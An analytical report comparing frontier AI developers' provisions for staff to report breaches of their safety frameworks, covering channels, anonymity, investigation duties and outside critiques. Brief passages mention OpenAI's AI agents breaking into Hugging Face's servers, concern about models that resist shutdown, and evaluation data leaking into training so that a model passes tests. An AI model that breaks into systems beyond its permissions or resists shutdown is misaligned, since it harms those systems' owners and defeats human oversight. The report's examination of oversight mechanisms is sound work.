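The reporting policy's scope also matters because Anthropic now has two frameworks. In December 2025 it published the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations. That framework covers some risks, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for which the Responsible Scaling Policy has no capability threshold. If a team skipped a cyberattack test that only the compliance framework requires, the lapse could be legally more serious than a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the reporting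 policy would not cover it. An employee who noticed it would have to find out which other procedure applies.

According to AIWI, Anthropic stated that separate policies handle violations of law and misconduct unrelated to the framework, and those policies were not public in December 2025. They probably explain why Anthropic's survey answers don't match the policy it published. In November 2025 Anthropic answered that its policy covered credible safety concerns that break no specific rule, pressure to compromise safety standards, and misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators or the public. The policy it published a month later covers these only if they also breach the framework. If the answers described all of Anthropic's policies together, they may well be accurate, but outsiders can read only the policy on framework breaches.

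### Outside criticism

AIWI's review of the December edition was friendly. It described Anthropic as the second major AI company to publish such a policy, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. It also welcomed Anthropic's commitment to check compliance with the policy through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews", which no other frontier company had made publicly. AIWI noted that it did not know what Anthropic would measure or who would review it.

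The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) complained mainly that the policy was incomplete. It had been campaigning since July 2025 for companies to publish their policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* set out the minimum it asked for, which included complete documents and detailed reporting channels. Anthropic had met that standard for only one subject. The February edition has more channels but hides the names of the people who receive the reports.

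AIWI also asked for clarification on two points. The first was who could use the policy. Anthropic had written it for employees and board members, but it seemed also to cover research partners and organizations that evaluate the company's models. AIWI could not tell how much of the rest of the workforce it covered, which matters for contractors. The second was which law Anthropic meant when it stated that it considers internal reports of noncompliance to be legally protected from retaliation. A company cannot bring a report under a statute by declaring it protected, so a court might not agree with Anthropic's statement.

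AIWI's most important request was that Anthropic publish how many reports it received, how many were anonymous, how often retaliation followed, and how satisfied reporters were. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, had raised the same point with Transformer just before publication, calling it "Level 2 transparency". A high share of anonymous reports, for instance, might suggest that staff do not trust the company with their names. According to AIWI, Anthropic had already shared some information informally about how the system was used, in a review of its framework with METR.

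Two months later, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its own looser promise of periodic information in the same month that it improved the reporting channels.

AIWI cited data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, to support its case for scrutiny. About 75% of successful whistleblowers there had first reported internally, as had the people in 95% of the retaliation cases that the commission documented. These figures show why employees would want to know who will read a report before they use the channel. They do not show that internal reporting causes retaliation at that rate, because most whistleblowers start internally and an employer can hardly retaliate against someone it does not know about.

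AIWI announced an in-depth evaluation of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, using an assessment framework from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. Anthropic did not mention AIWI's questions in its public note on the February edition.

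## OpenAI's clause and the policy it points to

OpenAI's two-sentence reporting clause refers staff to the Raising Concerns Policy, a company-wide document that also covers fraud, harassment and leaks. That policy, which management can rewrite, contains almost everything an employee would want to know before making a report. Anthropic has a separate policy that covers only breaches of its framework, whereas how OpenAI handles a breach depends on what kind of concern the company decides it is.

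### The beta version had no clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated December 18, 2023, contains no instructions for staff who suspect a breach, but it does set out a chain of oversight. A Preparedness team would test models and send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's leadership and the board. The SAG would recommend what to do, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

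Under the heading "Accountability", OpenAI promised independent audits of its evaluations, access for outside researchers and governments, and safety drills. None of these measures gives a role to an employee who thinks a colleague skipped a step.

Two other provisions came a little closer. A team that thought the framework needed changing could make a written case to the SAG, and the Preparedness team could ask the SAG to deal urgently with a fast-developing risk. But only teams could use these routes, and neither was meant for reporting breaches. OpenAI also promised to document its reports and decisions and make them visible inside the company, with redactions. Staff could therefore compare the company's actions with its promises, but the framework gave them no channel for reporting a discrepancy.

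According to its post about the policy (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI launched the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service that accepts anonymous reports, in April 2024, while the beta was in force. The Raising Concerns Policy became public that October. For the last six months of the beta, employees could read a public policy on reporting but had to infer that it covered the framework.

### Two sentences in version 2

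Section 5.1 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 15, 2025) has a clause headed "Noncompliance". It lets any employee raise concerns about potential violations of the framework, "or about its implementation", through the Raising Concerns Policy. In the same clause, OpenAI commits to track and "appropriately investigate" any potential noncompliance and to take corrective action where reports are substantiated.

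The wording about implementation is useful because version 2 leaves a great deal to judgment. In ambiguous cases, the SAG decides whether the framework covers a model. Whether a model has reached a capability threshold is also a "holistic" judgment, which test results inform but do not settle. An employee who thinks the SAG judged badly may be unable to point to a broken rule, but can still raise a concern about implementation. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its nearest equivalent, the pathway for raising any issue related to its framework.

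However, OpenAI's duty to track and investigate covers only potential noncompliance, so the company can listen to a concern about implementation and do nothing further without breaching the clause.

The release of Astra shows how fine the distinction can be between a potential violation and a concern about implementation. Under version 2, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had done so, and the announcement includes a part on the safeguards that such capabilities require. An employee who believed that OpenAI had specified them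 too late could report a potential violation. An employee who believed that OpenAI should have updated the framework first would have only a concern about implementation, because OpenAI expected to make the update but did not promise to.

The clause does not name a recipient, offer anonymity, provide a bypass route or require anyone to tell the board. These gaps matter because the SAG oversees adherence to the framework, and the chief executive or a delegate appoints the SAG's members and chair, makes the final decision on each release, and can decide without the SAG's participation. An employee who suspects a serious breach will therefore often suspect a decision by the SAG or the chief executive, and the clause itself provides no way around either. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from management, but only if it knows what to ask for.

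### A sentence close to Anthropic's

OpenAI's second sentence is very similar to one in Anthropic's version 2.0, published six months earlier. Both companies extend the duty to breaches "reported or otherwise identified" and promise "appropriate and proportional" corrective action. OpenAI had read Anthropic's text, since it notes in a footnote that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy.

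OpenAI's version commits the company to less than Anthropic's did. It adds "appropriately" before "investigate", which lets OpenAI decide how thorough an investigation should be. It omits Anthropic's duty to document the corrective action and the regular updates on noncompliance that Anthropic's board was to receive. OpenAI's text has since become stronger on one point, because Anthropic now has to investigate only the reports it receives, while OpenAI must still investigate a breach found by an audit.

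OpenAI did not draw attention to the clause. An appendix to version 2 lists twelve key changes from the beta, and staff reporting is not among them. The last item, on governance, covers the SAG's responsibility for adherence and its advice on releases. OpenAI introduced the list with "Key changes include", so it did not present the list as complete.

The list also omits a change that makes breaches harder for staff to notice. In the beta, OpenAI promised to make reports and decisions visible within the company, subject to redaction. Version 2 adds a right to report, but instead of that visibility it lets employees request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee now has to suspect something before asking, and the summary may leave out the detail that would confirm the suspicion.

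### What the policy adds

The table shows the clause alongside the two published editions of the policy. The link in version 2 of the framework leads to the October 2024 edition, which OpenAI replaced in January 2026 without reissuing the framework.

| Feature | Clause, April 2025 | Policy, October 2024 | Policy, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | "Any employee" | Officers, employees and extended workers | The same groups, plus interns, agents and anyone else providing services |
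| What they may report | Violations of the framework and concerns about its implementation | Violations of law or company policy on AI safety | Noncompliance with the framework, by name, and other safety risks |
| Recipient | None | A manager, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line | Normal business channels, Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Anonymity | None | Through the Integrity Line | Through the Integrity Line |
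| Bypass route | None | Only the choice of channel | The choice of channel, and a conflict check for misconduct reports |
| Duty to investigate | Any potential noncompliance, "appropriately" | Violations of law, regulation or the Employee Handbook | A review that is not a formal investigation, unless the report alleges misconduct |
| Reporting to the board | None | Certain categories, to the Audit Committee | Possible, to the Safety and Security Committee or the Audit Committee |
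| Disclosure to the public | None | None | None |
| Protection from retaliation | None | Yes | Yes |

The clause mentions only employees, but both editions of the policy also cover extended workers, OpenAI's term for people who work for it through another employer. Under the 2026 edition, extended workers should go to their own employer first if a misconduct concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency.

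### The October 2024 edition

The three-page first edition of the policy (OpenAI, 2024) listed nine kinds of concern that staff might raise. One was AI safety, defined as violations of laws, regulation or company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. The list did not name the Preparedness Framework, but the framework seems to fall under "company policies".

It was less clear what happened after a report. OpenAI described two tracks. Allegations of misconduct went to staff who investigated violations of law, regulation or the Employee Handbook. Concerns about business or policy decisions, such as "launches", went to the teams responsible for the subject. A breach of the framework fits neither track well. It violates company policy, but the framework is not the Employee Handbook, and the breach would usually come to light in a decision to launch a model. If OpenAI had treated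 a report of such a breach as a complaint about a launch, the report would have gone to the people who managed the launch.

In the clause it adopted in April 2025, OpenAI promised to investigate potential noncompliance, but the clause linked to a policy under which a report of noncompliance might not reach an investigator. The clause should have taken precedence because it was the later and more specific commitment, but an employee reading both documents could not be sure that it would.

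The first edition also asked staff not to conduct their own review or investigation, in case they compromised the company's. This request is common in misconduct cases but awkward for breaches of a safety framework, because the evidence is in test records and an employee may have to look through several to know whether anything is wrong. The 2026 edition does not repeat the request.

### The January 2026 edition

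The second edition, which takes effect on January 12, 2026, separates AI safety concerns from misconduct. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society (OpenAI, 2026). "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" is the first example. Others include gaps in launch processes, insufficient safeguards against known risks, and emerging risks from new capabilities. An employee no longer has to show that anyone broke a rule, a requirement that is one of the main limits on Anthropic's policy.

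The Compliance team reviews these concerns with subject-matter experts. It may conclude that the right people have made the decision, or it may escalate the matter to senior leadership, the SAG or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but no escalation is required. It would be odd to send the SAG a complaint about a release it recommended, but the policy does not rule that out.

OpenAI also writes that this review "is not considered a formal investigation". The review is meant to determine whether the right decision makers are deciding with sufficient information. That is a sensible test for disagreements about risk, where an investigator has no rule to apply, but a poor one for breaches. If OpenAI's chief executive read all the evidence and then approved releasing a model without the safeguards the framework requires, the decision would pass this test even though the release broke the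 framework.

A framework breach can also count as misconduct, which OpenAI does investigate, but only if it breaks the law or intentionally violates company policy. An employee who discovers that a required test never took place will seldom know whether someone skipped it on purpose. If Compliance classifies the report as a safety concern, nobody may ever formally investigate whether the omission was deliberate.

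OpenAI could reconcile the policy with the clause by arguing that an informal review is an "appropriate" investigation, and the wording allows this. It would be simpler to add a sentence to the policy committing Compliance to decide, for each report of noncompliance, whether the framework was breached.

The two categories differ in other ways that favor people who report misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances, and checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case. For a safety concern, Compliance promises only to tell the reporter when the review has ended. The policy sets no deadline for this and mentions no conflict check.

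Staff may also hesitate because of the tone. OpenAI encourages them to raise safety concerns through ordinary discussion first, although they can go to Compliance at any time. It asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether the decision was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, and if so to accept that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". A company whose researchers argue about risk every day needs some way to tell disagreement from a complaint, but a junior employee who has noticed a real breach could easily read this as advice to drop the matter.

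The policy's table of contents lists a revision history, but the published copy does not include one, so readers have to compare the two editions to see what changed.

### Anonymity

Both editions allow anonymous reports only through the Integrity Line. In the second, OpenAI says it has no access to data identifying the reporter and can send questions through the line without learning who is answering. Compliance manages the line, so the team that receives an anonymous report also runs the review.

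The October 2024 edition prohibited OpenAI personnel from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report through the line. The January 2026 edition has no such ban. In it, OpenAI promises to respect requests for anonymity, and anyone who unmasked a reporter in order to punish them would still break the rule against retaliation. But a manager who tried to identify a reporter by asking the team who had seen a particular test result would have broken the old rule and might not break the new one. The change matters most for safety reports, where only a handful of people may know the facts.

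OpenAI's written prohibition on retaliation is now stronger because it defines the term and includes subtle forms such as isolating someone. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a reporter who later received a poor review would have to show that it was not honest.

### Reporting outside the company

In 2024 OpenAI wrote that it did not prohibit staff from reporting to agencies that enforce the law, and named three US examples, including the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2026 it uses warmer language, saying that staff are "always free" to go to an outside authority, need not tell the company first, and are protected from retaliation if they act in good faith. It also names Congress and the California Attorney General, whose hotline accepts reports of SB 53 breaches.

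All of these recipients are public authorities. The list does not include journalists or independent evaluators, so an employee who takes evidence of a breach to an evaluator such as METR cannot rely on this part of the policy. OpenAI also wrote in its post on the policy that agreements with current and former employees still forbid them to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

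That boundary came under scrutiny in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in after its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the three had violated policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

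The case shows that an employee can talk to an outside evaluator as part of the job and still end up in a dispute over what they were allowed to share. It is not evidence that OpenAI ignores reports under the Raising Concerns Policy or punishes the people who make them, because neither side mentions such a report in that account. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, fewer people may use the internal channel too, whatever its rules.

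### AIWI's assessment

AIWI published *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment, two weeks after the new edition of the policy. It called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. AIWI had earlier sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 edition with 13 recommendations, and it found that the new edition significantly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the critique, so the overlap does not show that the critique caused the changes.

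The three critical improvements were a central role for Compliance, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and deadlines for replying to reporters. In the 2024 edition, AIWI had objected to the influence of the Legal team, whose duty is to the company, and had found it unclear which reports would lead to an independent investigation. The new category partly clarifies this, but most framework breaches will not lead to a formal investigation. AIWI did not comment on this limit, and it praised the deadlines without noting that OpenAI sets them out only for misconduct.

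AIWI was more critical of the policy's remaining gaps. The policy does not explain how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and senior management. It gives reporters who disagree with the outcome no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. Outside the EU, it does not require the company to get a reporter's consent before sharing identifying information. OpenAI also does not promise to publish figures on how staff use the system. AIWI listed several SB 53 requirements that the policy does not mention, such as quarterly reports to directors, though it acknowledged that OpenAI might meet them in practice.

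That allowance is fair, since a policy for employees need not describe every internal procedure. For example, OpenAI reported a power to investigate senior management in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, but neither edition of the policy mentions it. An employee considering reporting the chief executive would want to read about that power in the policy, and AIWI warned that well-informed insiders may avoid the channel if OpenAI does not settle such doubts.

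### The framework for California and the EU

OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026. It sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, mainly under SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new document has no clause on reporting noncompliance. The closest provision is in its chapter on safety incidents, which lists "employee escalation" as one of several ways OpenAI may detect an incident, along with automated monitoring, user feedback and notices from regulators or the press. If a team committed a breach by skipping a required evaluation but the model caused no harm, there might be no incident to escalate.

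Incidents get fuller treatment than noncompliance concerns. OpenAI's response teams investigate an incident's root cause, scope and impact, and may hold a retrospective. An employee whose concern fits both descriptions would do better to report it as an incident.

OpenAI has other ways to find breaches of this framework. It promises continuing legal and compliance reviews and an assessment at least every 12 months. If it identifies a failure to adhere to the EU Code, it commits to drafting and carrying out a remediation plan. These duties fall on the company's own reviewers, and the document does not explain how an employee's knowledge would reach them.

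The gap matters in practice because the two frameworks cover different ground. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in version 2, but the new framework covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations. It also commits OpenAI to deciding every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. An employee who saw the company miss that deadline could not rely on the clause, which applies only to the Preparedness Framework. They could still use the Raising Concerns Policy, which defines safety concerns broadly and counts violations of law as misconduct. But OpenAI wrote the January 2026 edition of that policy four months before the new framework appeared, so the policy does not mention it. As at Anthropic, the framework with legal force has no published reporting clause.

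### The rewrite

As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new Preparedness Framework that, according to Constantin, it was writing in August. Its August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level as evidence of growing risk. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, has sections on containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use, protecting public releases and responding to incidents, but none of its headings mentions a new framework or staff reporting.

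Version 2 therefore still seems to contain the current clause. OpenAI can change it more easily than Anthropic can change its own. The SAG reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board may reverse the decision, but the framework does not require board approval. It also does not require OpenAI to list every change, so readers of the next version will have to check section 5.1 to see whether the clause has changed.

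## What Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks say about staff reporting

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its safety framework, and none of them contains a clause on reporting noncompliance. Meta had no clause either until April 2026, when it promised a reporting procedure that it was still writing. Employees who notice a breach of the framework at either company have therefore had to rely on general channels that also handle matters such as harassment and fraud.

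| Version | How staff can report a breach | Nearest governance provision |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 17, 2024 | No provision | A plan to explore alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" to test results |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 4, 2025 | No provision | Three named councils, one of which reviews implementation |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 22, 2025 | No provision | Review by an unnamed "governance function", and a yearly check of adherence |
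| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 17, 2026 | No provision | The same, plus a paragraph on governance |
| Meta 1.0 and 1.1, dated February 3, 2025 | No provision | Release decisions by "a leadership team" |
| Meta 2, April 7, 2026 | Through a protocol under development | Two named executives, and an internal governance function |

### Google DeepMind's four versions

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has no governance section. It mainly defines Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards, and describes the measures the company would take as a model approached them. Under future work, Google DeepMind said it was exploring internal policies on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when, for example, a model reached a test threshold. Such a policy would inform those bodies of test results, but it would not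 help an employee report that a team had skipped a test. The company called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it in place by early 2025.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) came closest to naming a recipient for staff reports. When test results warned that a model might be nearing a critical level, the company would draw up a response plan and have it approved by bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also "periodically review the implementation of the Framework". An employee who found a lapse could therefore work out who should hear about it. But the council had no stated duty to accept reports from staff, and it might already have approved the plan the employee was complaining about.

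Seven months later, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) no longer named the reviewing bodies and instead assigned reviews to "the appropriate governance function". The company may simply have wanted to reorganize committees without revising the framework each time. Still, outsiders can no longer tell who is accountable, and a new employee has to ask a colleague.

Version 3.0 added a yearly assessment of whether the company is adhering to the framework. Google DeepMind also promised to act sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its adherence has been materially undermined. Employees are the obvious source of evidence for such a belief, but the framework gives them no way to report it to whoever decides whether the grounds exist. The assessment goes to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", and the company does not promise to publish it.

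Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was the latest on the company's website on July 29, 2026. Its new governance section, a single paragraph, describes the company's internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and refers to "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight". In context, these procedures let reviewers pass a difficult case to someone more senior. Employees outside the review may also be able to use them, but the paragraph does not indicate this. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called the governance section thin and noted that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

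Version 3.1 does mention staff elsewhere, as a security risk. Google DeepMind raised its recommended security for several kinds of dangerous model, giving dedicated insider risk teams and background checks as examples. These are sensible precautions against theft, but an employee who looks through test records outside their own project to confirm a suspected breach could look like an insider threat to those teams. A reporting clause could reassure staff that gathering evidence for a report in good faith is acceptable.

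### What Google's staff would use instead

Google DeepMind's employees work for Google, so they can report concerns under its Code of Conduct. Google asks employees to speak up about possible violations of the code, its policies or the law, and they can go to a manager, human resources or the company's ethics staff. It prohibits retaliation against anyone who reports a violation or takes part in an investigation.

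In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said that their whistleblowing functions can investigate senior management and hire outside experts on their own authority. Meta gave no such answer. Outsiders have little to check Google DeepMind's answer against, because its framework does not mention these powers and Google was not one of the two companies that AIWI found had published a whistleblowing policy by December 2025.

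### Meta's first framework

Meta published its first framework on February 3, 2025. The AGORA archive gives the same date to a text labeled version 1.1 (Meta, 2025), though Meta's change log does not list a version 1.1. The archived text has no clause on staff reporting. The closest passage covers model approval, in which "a leadership team" would ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta did not name the team's members. It wrote that discussions in its centralized review process would keep senior decision-makers involved throughout a model's development, but it did not explain how an employee could start such a discussion.

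Meta's first framework did not mention the company's existing general whistleblower and complaint policy, so employees had to infer that they could complain about a breach of the framework. The 2026 framework mentions the policy.

### Meta's clause of April 2026

In the "Reporting" section of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the renamed second version of its framework, Meta writes that it "is developing further protocols" for reporting noncompliance with the framework. These will let employees report confidentially or, if they choose, anonymously. Meta also plans to give the person who reported regular updates on the status of the report and any steps taken to resolve the issue. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises such updates in its clause.

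Meta's staff will be able to report not only noncompliance but also a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk. Someone who believes that Meta followed its rules and still built a dangerous model could therefore report it. The standard is high, and a vague worry about a new capability might not meet it, but Anthropic's clause has no equivalent provision.

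The weak point of Meta's clause is its choice of recipients. Under the clause, every report will "ultimately" reach the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the internal governance function. The two executives assign each model its risk level and decide whether to deploy it, so a report that a model was released without the required tests will reach the people who allowed the release. Anthropic's clause had a similar weakness between 2024 and 2026, but it at least required a separate policy for escalating complaints about the RSO to the board. Meta's clause has no such route and, as worded, guarantees that an accused executive receives the accusation.

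The third recipient, the internal governance function, is more promising. Meta describes it as a team that periodically reviews the company's risk management and oversees product teams' compliance, with enough access and resources to do so. The team does not approve models, so it could investigate the two executives more credibly than they could investigate themselves. But the clause does not require this team or anyone else to investigate, or to tell the board, whose role in the framework is general oversight of product and regulatory compliance.

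Because the executives see every report, anonymity matters more here than at Anthropic, where staff can choose a recipient. An engineer who reports by name has to trust two of the most senior people in Meta's AI organization to keep the report confidential. The clause explicitly promises protection from retaliation to employees who report in good faith or who "decline to engage in unlawful conduct". The second protection is unusual and useful, but it covers someone who refuses to take part in a breach of the framework only if the breach is also illegal.

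Meta's framework describes all of this as something still to be done. Meta set no deadline for the protocol and does not appear to have published it. The change log lists "whistleblower and non-compliance reporting protocols" among the additions in version 2, without noting that they were unfinished. Anthropic's first clause, in 2023, was also a promise to write a policy later, but it was tied to a more dangerous class of model, whereas Meta was applying its framework from the start. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the framework on April 8, together with a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers an upgrade assessed under the same framework in July.

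### What a Meta employee could report

Some rules in version 2 are precise enough for an employee to recognize a breach. In its cybersecurity tests, for example, Meta starts with simple hacking exercises and measures how often a model solves one within ten attempts. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and promises not to deploy it as planned until harder tests are complete. An engineer who saw the model go live before then would have a clear breach to report.

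Under another rule, Meta withholds certain evaluations from the teams that train its models, so that a model cannot simply learn to pass them. If questions from those evaluations ended up in the training data, people on the training team would be the most likely to notice. Outside evaluators could not easily find out, and the model's good scores would hide the problem.

Meta's framework is inconsistent about who can approve a deployment. One section allows either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk to do so, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. An employee who learned that the director had approved a model alone could not be sure that this was a breach. The same two executives confirm each new version of the framework, so they could settle the question by rewriting it, and the framework does not require board approval for the change.

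Meta also softened its main thresholds in the version that introduced the clause. It changed the measure for the most dangerous models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for the next level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical change is smaller than the change in labels, since the first framework already allowed Meta to reduce a model's risk and then proceed. But an employee who objects to a release now has to show that the safeguards were insufficient or that Meta had not validated them, which is harder than pointing to a release that the framework prohibited.

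### Is a general code of conduct enough?

Google DeepMind could argue that it needs no reporting clause because Google's Code of Conduct already provides channels, investigators and protection from retaliation. This is a strong argument because a general code covers every document the company publishes, whereas Anthropic's reporting policy and OpenAI's clause each cover only one of their company's two frameworks. Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta appears to have published a separate framework for California or the EU, whose Code of Practice Meta declined to sign. With a single code, employees also do not have to work out which procedure applies before they complain.

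A traditional objection is that a voluntary framework is neither law nor company policy, so such a code would not cover breaches of it. Google DeepMind's descriptions partly support this. The company calls the framework "a set of protocols" based on "early and evolving research" and presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole field. In 2024, an investigator could reasonably have concluded that a missed test was a change of research plan.

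California's SB 53 largely removes that objection. According to METR's overview of frontier AI regulation, a large developer's commitments in its published framework are now legally binding, and a breach can cost up to one million dollars per violation. A code that covers violations of law should therefore cover breaches of that framework. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that all employees can most likely use it to report violations of the law, including of SB 53 itself. If version 3.1 is the framework Google relies on in California, its staff have a channel for reporting breaches of the framework, whether or not the document mentions one.

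But the law only binds the company to what it has promised, and many of Google DeepMind's promises leave room for judgment. For example, when a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind can apply the recommended security or "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". An employee who thinks that assessment is wrong has no violation to report under a general code. OpenAI's clause, which covers concerns about how the company implements its framework, would at least let the employee raise it.

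A harder problem is that investigators may lack the technical knowledge to assess a report. Suppose a Google researcher sees colleagues using a powerful model to automate AI research, and believes nobody has reviewed the safety case, the written argument that the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework requires that review before a "high-risk" internal deployment of a model that has reached the relevant critical level. To decide whether this was a breach, an investigator would have to establish whether the model had substantially accelerated AI progress and whether the use counted as high-risk. People who normally investigate expense fraud or harassment could hardly do that alone. They would probably ask the safety team, which may include people who made the original judgment.

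Google DeepMind reported in the survey that it can hire outside experts, which could solve this problem if the company did so and gave them access to confidential test records. Meta has the opposite problem, because the people who receive reports there include executives who understand the tests thoroughly but also have the most reason to defend the result. OpenAI's 2026 policy falls between the two. It has a compliance team that consults subject-matter experts, but it does not treat the review as a formal investigation.

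Meta's own choice also counts against the argument, because it decided to write a further protocol for this framework even though it already had what it calls a "comprehensive" whistleblower and complaint policy. It may have done so only because of SB 53, since the clause's wording on public danger resembles the law's. Even so, staff can read in the new text that breaking the framework is something to report, whereas with only a general code they would have to work that out themselves.

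Google's general code is probably adequate as a channel for staff reports. It is weaker as a public commitment, because outsiders cannot tell how the company would handle a report about the framework, and Google could change its practice without changing any public text. Google DeepMind could fix much of this by adding two sentences to the framework. One could refer staff to the code and confirm that breaching the framework violates company policy. The other could commit investigators to consulting a technical expert who had no part in the decision in question.

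## What Microsoft's and xAI's frameworks say about staff reporting

Microsoft's framework refers staff to the company's general channels and confirms that they can use them for concerns about the framework. Google DeepMind's framework could do much the same with one more sentence. xAI's framework had a reporting clause from its first draft in February 2025 until June 2026, when the company removed it. xAI is the only one of the six developers to have dropped its clause altogether.

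### Microsoft's clause

In the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025), Microsoft wrote that employees "have the ability to report" concerns about the framework, about how the company implements it, and about the company's wider AI governance. It referred them to its "existing concern reporting channels", promised protection from retaliation and offered anonymity.

Like OpenAI's clause, Microsoft's covers implementation, so an employee need not show that anyone broke a rule. It also covers AI governance, so employees can complain that the rules themselves are inadequate. In February 2026, for example, Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, but it is still working out how to test for them. An employee worried about a model that resists shutdown has no threshold to cite, but can still raise the concern under the clause.

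The same revision reworded the clause. In the 2026 version, Microsoft writes that all employees "are encouraged to report" concerns, and it calls the channels "internal". It kept anonymity and protection from retaliation, and added that Trust Code, its yearly companywide course on business conduct, reinforces the importance of speaking up. The course will reach many people who never open the framework. But neither version commits Microsoft to doing anything with the reports it receives. The change log does not mention the changes to this clause, which presumably fall under "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency".

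Like OpenAI, Microsoft promises more in response to incidents than to reports of noncompliance. Its framework separately offers employees, customers and outsiders channels for reporting possible vulnerabilities or incidents. If Microsoft identifies a serious incident, it promises to investigate, notify regulators and affected customers as appropriate, and review what happened. A report that a team skipped a safety test triggers none of these steps unless an incident follows.

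The 2026 version also made one kind of breach harder to identify. Microsoft screens its most advanced models for early signs of dangerous abilities, and examines more closely any that show them. In 2025 it promised to repeat the closer examination at least every six months. It now promises to do so only after a material change to the deployed model's risk profile, although it still repeats the screening every six months. An employee who thinks Microsoft has skipped a closer examination can no longer point to a missed date and has to argue that a change was material. The clause is broad enough to cover that concern, because it is about implementation.

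The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, approve each deployment and also judge whether the staff who recommended it acted in good faith. The clause gives staff no way to bypass these officers and does not specify where a report about them would go. The sentence before the clause makes the framework subject to independent internal audit and board oversight, but Microsoft does not say that auditors or directors receive staff reports.

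### The channels behind Microsoft's clause

Microsoft's main reporting channel is the Microsoft Integrity Portal. A company memo reproduced in Neowin's *Microsoft now lets employees raise concerns anonymously* describes it as the way to raise concerns about workplace behavior, legal and ethical matters, and digital and physical security. On November 5, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced an addition to the portal called Trusted Technology Review (Sharma, 2025, *New Microsoft Feature Lets Staff Flag Product Misuse*). Staff can use it to formally request scrutiny of projects that they believe raise ethical or human rights questions (HR Grapevine, 2025, *Microsoft launches new tool for employees to report tech misuse concerns*).

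Microsoft added this option amid a dispute over how customers use its technology, including its alleged involvement in surveillance linked to Israel's military. Although the option was not a response to problems with model testing, the memo refers to concerns about how Microsoft technology is "developed and deployed", which is broad enough to include a breach of the framework.

An employee who discovers a skipped test therefore has at least two plausible options in the portal: reporting a legal or ethical concern, or requesting a technology review. The framework does not specify which to use. The choice could matter because requesting a review sounds more like asking for a second opinion than alleging a breach.

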